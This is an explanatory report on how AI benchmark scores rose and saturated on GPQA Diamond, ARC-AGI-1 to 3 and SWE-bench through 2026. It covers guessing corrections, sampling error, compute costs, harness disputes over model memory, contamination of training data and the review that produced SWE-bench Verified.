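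If the ceiling is 96.5%, the leading models have reached it. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 97% as the highest score by any model and 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's latest flagship. A score of 97% means about 192 correct answers, so a model that answered every sound question correctly would also have matched one of the seven suspect keys, no more than guessing would produce. This is weak evidence that the top models have not simply memorised the keys, since memorisation would reproduce the wrong ones too. The sound questions could still have leaked, because GPQA is public. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before reading its transcripts, to keep the questions out of training data.

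### The last few points

Scores rose more slowly after Gemini 3 Pro. *GPQA Diamond*, There's AI For That's list of developers' figures, gives 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, 93.8% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave 96.0% in September 2026. Scores had risen 2.8 points, or five or six questions, in nine months. In the nine months before Gemini 3 Pro came out, the best score in Epoch AI's runs rose 13 points, from 80% to 93%.

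OpenAI's 96.0% is the best result at any effort setting, and outside testers got nearly the same. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% and 96.1% at two settings, and Epoch AI's best run gave 95.8%. The setting can matter more than these differences suggest. Epoch AI's scores for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, were 84.8% at low effort, 91.9% at high and 93.1% at maximum. Only the maximum setting passes 92.5%, so whether the model is near the ceiling depends on how much inference compute the tester allows.

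With 198 questions, each one is worth half a point, and the standard error is large compared with these steps. For Gemini 3 Pro's 93%, it comes to:

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 198) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 89.4% to 96.6%. After correction, it runs from 86% to 95%, with 90% well inside it. Averaging many runs helps only a little, because it reduces the chance variation between runs but not the variation that comes from using these 198 questions instead of others. Even with repeated runs, Epoch AI gives a standard error of 1.5 points for Kimi K3 at maximum effort.

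Sampling error also affects comparisons between models. In OpenAI's table for September 2026, six models from three developers score between 92.6% (Claude Fable 5) and 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra). Even this 3.4-point gap could be due to chance, because its standard error is about 2.3 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues gives a similar result. For the best and fifth-best scores on Vals AI's leaderboard, 95.45% and 93.94%, the index is 0.97 with their default setting and 0.64 with the full number of questions. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA on new models because scores have saturated.

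### Landmarks

| Landmark, after correction | Date | Model | Measured by | Months since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score, 19% | November 2023 | GPT-4 | GPQA's creators | 0 |
| Halfway, 70% | September 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 10 |
| Near ceiling, 91% | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Epoch AI | 24 |

In Epoch AI's runs, the halfway date would be December 2024, when OpenAI released the full o1. Without the correction, Claude 3 Opus would have reached halfway in early 2024.

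The date when scores came near the ceiling is less sensitive to the correction. Using developers' figures alone would move it only from November to December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2%. Allowing for seven faulty questions would make the raw score needed 0.25 + 0.9 × (0.965 − 0.25) = 89.3%. Gemini 3 Pro passed that in tests by Google, Epoch AI and Vals AI, so the date would stay in November.

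OpenAI got halfway in two model generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o to o1, or in one if GPT-4o doesn't count as a new flagship. It reached 92.5% with GPT-5.2 Pro in six generations, counting GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 separately, or in one by major version number. In Epoch AI's runs, nine models from four developers raised the record between the launch of GPQA and Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI tested each of Google's Pro models in the same way, so their scores are more comparable. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 34%, the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Epoch AI tested scored 46%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 66%, the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 84% and Gemini 3 Pro 93%. Corrected for guessing, the scores rose from 12% to 28%, 55%, 79% and 91% over four generations and 21 months.

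## ARC-AGI: three versions of a puzzle test, 2019 to 2026

ARC-AGI consists of puzzles that need no special knowledge, unlike MATH and GPQA, which test knowledge that takes people years to acquire. Yet for almost five years language models could solve hardly any of the ARC-AGI puzzles. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. It released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

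ARC-AGI-2 has the same kind of puzzle as ARC-AGI-1, but with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games and is scored differently. A score on one version is a poor guide to the score on another, so each version has its own curve and landmarks.

### How a puzzle works, and why Chollet built the test

A task shows a few pairs of grids, each an input and its output, that all follow the same unstated rule. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce its output. In this invented example, each number stands for a colour and 0 is an empty cell:

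```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 2 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      4 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      3 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 6  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 2 0      0 0 5     3 0 5      4 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Example 1 fits at least three rules. Coloured cells may move two rows down, the whole grid may flip upside down, or coloured cells may fall to the bottom. Example 2 leaves only falling, because the 3 moved down a single row and a flip would have put the 5 at the top. In the test grid, the 6 therefore falls to the bottom right corner. Neither example shows what happens to two cells in the same column, but people assume that objects are solid, so they stack the two 4s:

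```
0 0 0
4 0 0
4 0 6
```

Real puzzles are usually harder, with grids of up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to get the whole output right. Even a 3 × 3 grid can be filled in a billion ways, so random guessing would score about 0%.

Psychologists use the term Core Knowledge for the basic grasp of objects, shapes and space that people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects are solid. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third version and reviews the first two, explains that the puzzles rely only on this kind of knowledge. A model that has read most of the web therefore has no obvious advantage.

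Chollet explained the design in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of general intelligence, because a developer can produce the skill with enough training on that task. A program can beat every human at Go and be unable to do anything else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, which requires tasks that it has not practised. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule and gives only a handful of examples, far too few for ordinary training. However, a developer could still train a model on millions of similar puzzles, and by 2026 the foundation believed that this had happened, whether or not developers had intended it.

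### Public, semi-private and private tasks

Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize uses a separate semi-private set to test commercial models. Because these models run on their developers' servers, there is a small risk that the tasks leak. ARC Prize keeps a fully private set for its annual contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Contest entries run without internet access and on limited hardware. For ARC-AGI-3, an entry gets one graphics processor for nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

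Scores on the three sets are not interchangeable. In one test with the same settings, OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% on the 400 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 75.7% on the 100 semi-private ones. The scores below are for the semi-private sets unless noted.

### ARC-AGI-1: five years near the floor

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-4o could already solve most MATH problems by then.

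Programs built specially for the puzzles did better. The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks. It had a library of hand-written grid operations, such as flipping or recolouring, and tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into its output. If the library contained an operation that made cells fall, the program would solve the invented puzzle above in one step. But 100 operations can form a million sequences of three and ten billion sequences of five, so this method could find only rules that took a few operations. Most ARC programs worked this way for the next three years.

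The 2024 contest offered more than $1 million in prizes and drew 1,430 teams. The best score was 53.5% on the private set, and neural networks did well for the first time. Their main technique was test-time training, in which a system briefly trains its model on a puzzle's examples before answering the puzzle. ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of contest entries that each used little computing power could score 81% on the private set.

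### The o3 preview at two compute settings

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published results for the preview of o3. At OpenAI's request, it tested two settings, which differed in how many attempts the model made at each task:

| Setting | Attempts per task | Tokens per task | Semi-private score | Public score | Cost per semi-private task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | 75.7% | 82.8% | $26 |
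| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 |

Both settings used roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the high setting appears to be the same model making about 170 times as many attempts. The extra compute cut the share of unsolved tasks from 24.3% to 12.5%, which is about 12 more puzzles solved out of 100. Each additional puzzle cost about $38,000, compared with the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people to solve one.

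The dollar figures have changed because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 at the time. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted $6,677 for the low-compute run on all 400 public tasks, or about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize later switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which works out at $600 per million. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that this raised ARC Prize's estimate for the high setting from about $3,000 to about $30,000 a task. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million, which gives the $4,560 in the table. The number of tokens stayed the same, so it is a better measure of how much work the model did.

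### Why the scores jumped

In ARC Prize's announcement, Chollet argued that a language model without reasoning works like a store of small programs. It applies the one that best matches the prompt, so it fails on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Reasoning models can combine old programs into a new one, which takes the form of a chain of thought. Chollet suspected that o3 searched through many such chains and used a second model to judge them, but he called this speculation. If he was right, o3 worked similarly to the 2020 contest winner, with plain-language steps instead of hand-written operations.

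Results since then support part of this account. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in March 2026 that the latest models without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, so more pretraining (the main phase of training on huge amounts of text) was not enough. The jump also came in stages, with o1 scoring much higher than GPT-4o but much lower than o3.

But practice on similar puzzles probably helped too. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored lower, at 41% with low compute and 53% with medium, according to The Decoder. Those scores were still about ten times GPT-4o's, so reasoning models had clearly improved, but the preview's 87.5% overstated the performance of the model users could buy four months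 later.

By February 2026, an AI model could solve nearly all the puzzles cheaply. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported a verified score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a task. The o3 preview's best score was 10.5 points lower and cost almost 9,000 times as much. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's new model.

Scores have since stopped at 98.5%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, lists ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with exactly that score and none with a higher one. The test has 100 tasks, so a score of 98.5% leaves only one or two unsolved. Ten models are unlikely to have stopped at the same score by chance. The remaining tasks may just be hard, or they may have faulty or ambiguous answers, in which case 98.5% is the ceiling.

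### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 95% in 18 months

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have rules with several steps, or rules that depend on what a symbol in the grid stands for. People take about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Before release, ARC Prize tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to confirm that each one was solvable.

Scores fell back to near zero on ARC-AGI-2. According to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini scored 0% at launch in March 2025, and ARC Prize estimated about 4% for the o3 preview at low compute. A month later, The Decoder reported that the released o3 scored under 3%. Chollet had predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score below 30% even at high compute, and the reported scores were far lower than that.

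| Date | System | Kind of system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | Model | under 3% |
| 2025 contest | NVARC | Contest entry, private set | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Model | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | System built around Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| By February 2026 | Johan Land's system | System built around existing models | 72.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Model | 84.6% |
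| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Model | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Model | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Model | 95.8% |

NVARC, a small model of 4 billion parameters from a team at the chip maker NVIDIA, trained on artificial puzzles and then on the examples in each task. It cost about $0.20 a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces an ARC Prize post from December 2025, lists $2.20 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $30 for the system by Poetiq, a company whose software refines the answers of commercial models. From NVARC to Opus 4.5, and again from Opus 4.5 to Poetiq's system, the cost per task rose more than tenfold and the score rose about 15 points. The comparison is rough because NVARC's score is for the private set.

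Poetiq's score is hard to credit to the model alone, because Google trained Gemini 3 Pro but Poetiq's software decided how to use it and how much to spend. The same applies to Johan Land's system. Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, then scored higher than both without outside software. Its 84.6% was just short of the 85% threshold for the ARC Prize contest's grand prize, but that prize is for open-source entries on limited hardware, and nobody had won it by the end of the 2025 contest.

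The last three rows come from ARC Prize's results table. OpenAI also published GPT-6 Astra's 95.0%. The percentages fit a set of 120 tasks, so GPT-6 Astra solved about 114 and GPT-6.2 about 115. GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% has a standard error of 2.4 points, so its score could be a little above or below 90% on a different draw of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in the same month at its highest effort setting and 88.3% at the next setting down.

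The rise in scores may overstate how much better models became at solving new problems. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could defeat the test without seeing any private task, by having a model invent and solve similar puzzles, checking the answers by program and training on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this would cover most of the kinds of puzzle that could come up. The foundation's direct evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning during its ARC-AGI-2 test. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

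That shows that ARC material was in the model's training data, as expected for a well-known public benchmark, but not how much it raised the score. NVARC's team trained its model on artificial puzzles and still reached only 24%, so such training alone was not enough for a high score, at least for a small model on a small budget.

### ARC-AGI-3: games with a score for efficiency

The third version replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. On each turn the model receives a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press one of five keys, undo a move or click a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system for playing them. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

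ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. In ARC-AGI-2, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. The foundation also deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practising on the public games would help less.

The score compares the number of actions that a model takes on a level with a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game:

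level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize stops the model at five times the human count to limit costs. A model that uses fewer actions than people earns a small bonus. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed.

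Suppose a model completes the first four levels of a six-level game, taking twice as many actions as people on each. Those levels carry 10 of the 21 points of weight, so the model scores 0.25 × 10/21 = 11.9%, although it finished two thirds of the levels. It would score 25% if it finished all six at the same pace. A percentage on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not the share of games or levels that a model solved.

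Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical player scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

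### From 0.5% to 30% in four months

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 at 0.10%. A model that completed only the opening tutorial level of every six-level game, as efficiently as people do, would score 4.8%, so even the best models were mostly failing the tutorial levels.

Scores were higher in an earlier trial, a preview contest with three hidden games that ARC Prize ran in the summer of 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture and explored as widely as possible. The preview had different games, so its result isn't directly comparable with the later scores.

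Claude Opus 4.8 later raised the record to 1.5%, at a cost of more than $10,000 for the 55 games. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also announced a new system prompt, the instructions a model gets before the game, which explicitly invited the model to write notes for later turns. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because doing so would have cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the new prompt are therefore not directly comparable, but the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% is small compared with later gains.

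On 9 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% and became the first model to complete five of the public games. ARC Prize had time to test it only at high effort, which is below its maximum setting.

### The dispute over memory

ARC Prize had planned to run its official leaderboard without any harness, but in practice it used a very simple one, with a short prompt, no tools and the same interface for every developer. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it kept the harness simple because early outside teams had built elaborate ones around the public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with and without it. The foundation concluded that scores with such harnesses mostly measured how cleverly people had prepared for games they had already seen.

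OpenAI's models do much of their thinking in private reasoning messages. In July 2026, the company objected that the official harness discarded these messages after every action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many tokens.

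The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. Sol would probably have scored much lower than 38.3% on the semi-private games, because in the same official harness it scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. In comments that The Decoder added to its article, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between developers less even.

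### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort. The costs below are averages over the 55 semi-private games, rounded to the nearest $10:

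| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost per game | Provider Adapter cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $470 | $320 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $680 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $340 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $870 | $350 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $690 | $390 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $910 | $430 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference to scores in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, because a model that doesn't retain its plans has to work them out again on every turn.

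Oddly, the no-reasoning setting scored higher (35.2%) than the low-reasoning setting (17.5%) in the Standard harness. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the table supports OpenAI's diagnosis that lost memory was holding its models back.

ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels, and treats them as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can as efficiently as a person can, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features that its developer designed for it.

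OpenAI gave only the higher figure, 99.9%, in its launch text and said that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling. In July it argued that a test should use the settings customers get, because a score always reflects the settings as well as the model. By that argument, 62.7% is no purer a measure of Astra than 99.9%, since the Standard harness also involves a choice about what the model may remember.

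The 99.9% score is the better evidence of whether Astra can play unfamiliar games. The adapter contains no advice about the games, and the human players Astra was measured against could remember their plans between turns. People can also come to count a general feature as part of the model. *ARC-AGI-3* makes this point about chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and later became the core of o1.

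The Standard harness is better for measuring progress because ARC Prize has scores for earlier models under nearly the same conditions. In that harness, OpenAI's models scored 0.2% (GPT-5.4), 0.4% (GPT-5.5), 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra). TNW noted that many reports, including its own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from the Provider Adapter harness. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points came with the change of model in the Standard harness and 37 with the change of harness. The split would be different if the harness were changed first, but calculating it would require a semi-private score for Sol in the Provider Adapter.

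Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that other researchers went further, objecting that the adapter is proprietary and closed to rival developers. This is a fair reason not to rank companies by such scores, but ARC Prize has published its testing code and can run other developers' models with their own memory features. ARC Prize also said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

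At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model had worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to solve some games but need far more exploration than people. Computing for the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

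### Results since October 2026

Several models have now scored at or near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's results table lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon in early November, and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The table gives one score per model and does not name the harness. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 must be the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores probably come from that kind of harness too.

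A score of 100% means that GPT-6.2 completed every level of every game, and that within each game its efficiency was on average at least equal to the human baseline. There is no room above that, so ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the leading models in this harness. It still separates the rest very well:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
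| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores well above the ARC-AGI-2 record as it stood at the start of February 2026, but it can barely play the games. The grid puzzles and the games may measure partly different abilities, developers may have had more chance to train their models on grid puzzles, or both. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

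### Landmarks

| Version | Starting score | Halfway | Near ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (November 2019) | About 20%, 2020 contest winner, private set; 0% for GPT-3 | December 2024: o3 preview, 75.7% | By February 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About 4%, o3 preview (estimate) | December 2025: Poetiq's system, 54% | July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), Standard harness | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6 | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | Not reached by GPT-6 Astra |
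| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | No score at launch | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% |

The o3 preview passed 50% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, 61 months after the test's launch, using a great deal of computing. The contest record had also passed 50% on the private set that autumn, with a quite different approach that used little computing. ARC Prize published the contest results on 6 December, two weeks before the preview. The preview's 91.5% on the public tasks does not count as near the ceiling, because it scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks. Models came near the ceiling at most 14 months later. From GPT-3 to o3 was four model generations, if GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 each count as one.

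Scores on ARC-AGI-2 took nine months to reach 50% and 16 months to come near the maximum. A model without outside software had passed 50% by February 2026, when Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. On ARC-AGI-3, scores in the Standard harness took six months to reach 50%, over three generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra. A score of 50% is hard to reach on this version because the scoring rewards efficiency. It is slightly above OpenAI's estimate for the average human player on the easier public games.

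## SWE-bench: repairing real software, 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 bugs and feature requests from real software projects. A model receives a project's code and a written description of the problem, and it succeeds if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. As on MATH, random guessing would score about 0%.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report a fault as an issue, and a programmer who has a fix submits it as a pull request. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only tasks in which at least one test that failed before the fix passed after it.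 The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting its tests, and the average human fix adds or removes 33 lines.

### One task from bug report to verdict

One of the tasks comes from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user had asked for two charts side by side with a shared vertical axis, using the command `plt.subplots(ncols=2, sharey=1)`, and got an error. Programmers often write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", but matplotlib did not accept the numbers here. Claude 2, Anthropic's flagship in 2023, found the line that checks the setting and added 1 and 0 to the accepted values. Matplotlib's developers had changed the same line in a different way:

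```
Original:    if isinstance(sharey, bool):
Claude 2:    if isinstance(sharey, bool) or sharey == 1 or sharey == 0:
Developers:  if not isinstance(sharey, str):
```

A program then ran 40 tests that Claude 2 had never seen. On the original code, one had failed and 39 had passed, and now all 40 had to pass. Claude 2's patch, the file that lists its changes, passed them all. The program doesn't compare a patch with the developers' fix, so any change that passes the tests counts as a solution.

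The older tests catch fixes that break something else. In a task from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, the model SWE-Llama edited the right function but wrote it as if an optional setting were always on. A test with the setting off failed, so the model got no credit. When Claude 2 was given the correct files, 136 of its patches fixed the reported problem, but 26 of those broke something that had worked before and also got no credit.

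### Claude 2 and the search for the right files

Models in 2023 could not read a whole project at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, a standard search method, to choose the files. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, in this case the text of the issue. Claude 2 received as many of the top-ranked files as fitted into 13,000 tokens and wrote one patch. It could not open another file, run the code or try again. It solved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks, or about 45, which was the best result at launch.

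The search was partly responsible for that low score. At 13,000 tokens, only 26% of the tasks came with every file that the human fix had changed, and 65% came with none of them. Supplying more files lowered Claude 2's score to 1.87% at 27,000 tokens and 1.22% at 50,000, probably because of the irrelevant code they added.

Even when the researchers gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved only 4.8% of the tasks. It solved 5.9% when they also hid most of the irrelevant code in those files. In the run that scored 1.96%, only 43% of its patches were formatted well enough for a program to apply them to the code.

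### SWE-agent: the same models with better tools

Claude 3 Opus raised the record to 3.79% with the same search method. Changing the harness produced a much larger gain. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let the model work in many small steps and see the result of each one before choosing the next. The model can search the project, read a file 100 lines at a time, replace a range of lines and run programs, including the visible tests. If an edit would cause a syntax error, SWE-agent rejects it and shows the model the error.

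| Model | One patch from searched files | SWE-agent | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% | $0.13, then $1.59 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% | $0.25, then $2.59 |

SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score almost tenfold without any change to the model. Replacing Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus in the older set-up had only doubled the score. Claude 3 Opus gained less from SWE-agent and fell behind GPT-4 Turbo, probably because Yang and colleagues had designed the tools around GPT-4 Turbo. Each solved task also cost 10 to 12 times as much with SWE-agent, so part of the gain came from extra inference compute.

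Yang and colleagues tested which parts of the harness mattered on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset chosen to be more self-contained. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of the tasks with a single patch, 11.00% when it could use an ordinary command line and 18.00% with SWE-agent. About 8 points of the 15-point gain therefore came from being able to explore the project and run code, and 7 came from the specially designed tools. SWE-agent's score fell to 10.3% without the edit command and to 12.7% when the model saw whole files instead of 100 lines at a time.

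Other teams built their own harnesses over the following months. By August 2024, published scores for GPT-4 on Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the harness. The best agents had reached 20% on the full set and 43% on Lite.

### The Verified subset: a break in the curve

Some of the original tasks were nearly impossible to solve. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in which a user points out that a function ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, a solution must display a warning about that setting in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion that the model can't see.

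OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any one found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% and left about 540. OpenAI selected 500 of those, including as many of the long tasks as possible, and worked with the benchmark's creators to release them as SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024.

GPT-4o, running in an open-source harness called Agentless, scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified. The model and harness were the same, so the higher score did not reflect a more capable system. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, as the share that would take an experienced engineer more than an hour fell from about 22% to 9%. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed unfair tasks.

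These figures also give a rough idea of how unfair the removed tasks were. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that survived the review, those tasks account for 10.5 points of its 16% score on the full set. The other 5.5 points must come from the removed 68.3%, so GPT-4o solved about 8% of those. The removed tasks were therefore much harder to pass, but not all were impossible, which fits a review in which a single objection was enough to remove a task.

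Scores on the full set don't belong on the same curve as scores on Verified, which was released in August 2024. A post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, gives 33.83% as the best full-set score in April 2025, from an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best full-set score had risen from 20% to almost 34% in eight months, but a chart that put the new score next to GPT-4o's 33.2% on Verified would show almost no progress.

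### From 33% to 81% on Verified

In July 2025, the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent, a harness of 100 lines of Python, had scored 65% on Verified. That is about twice GPT-4o's score in the best open-source harness of August 2024. In 2024 a plain command line was clearly worse than specially designed tools, but a year later a minimal harness could solve most of the tasks. This is good evidence that most of the gain until then came from the models.

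The best score rose from 74.9% around August 2025 to 80.9% in February 2026. Luck could explain much of this last rise, because Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of up to six points between runs when they ran a single configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks.

Developers have also left out different numbers of tasks, usually because some would not run reliably on their machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. A model that scored 75% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it excludes would change GPT-5 mini's score by only 0.1 points.

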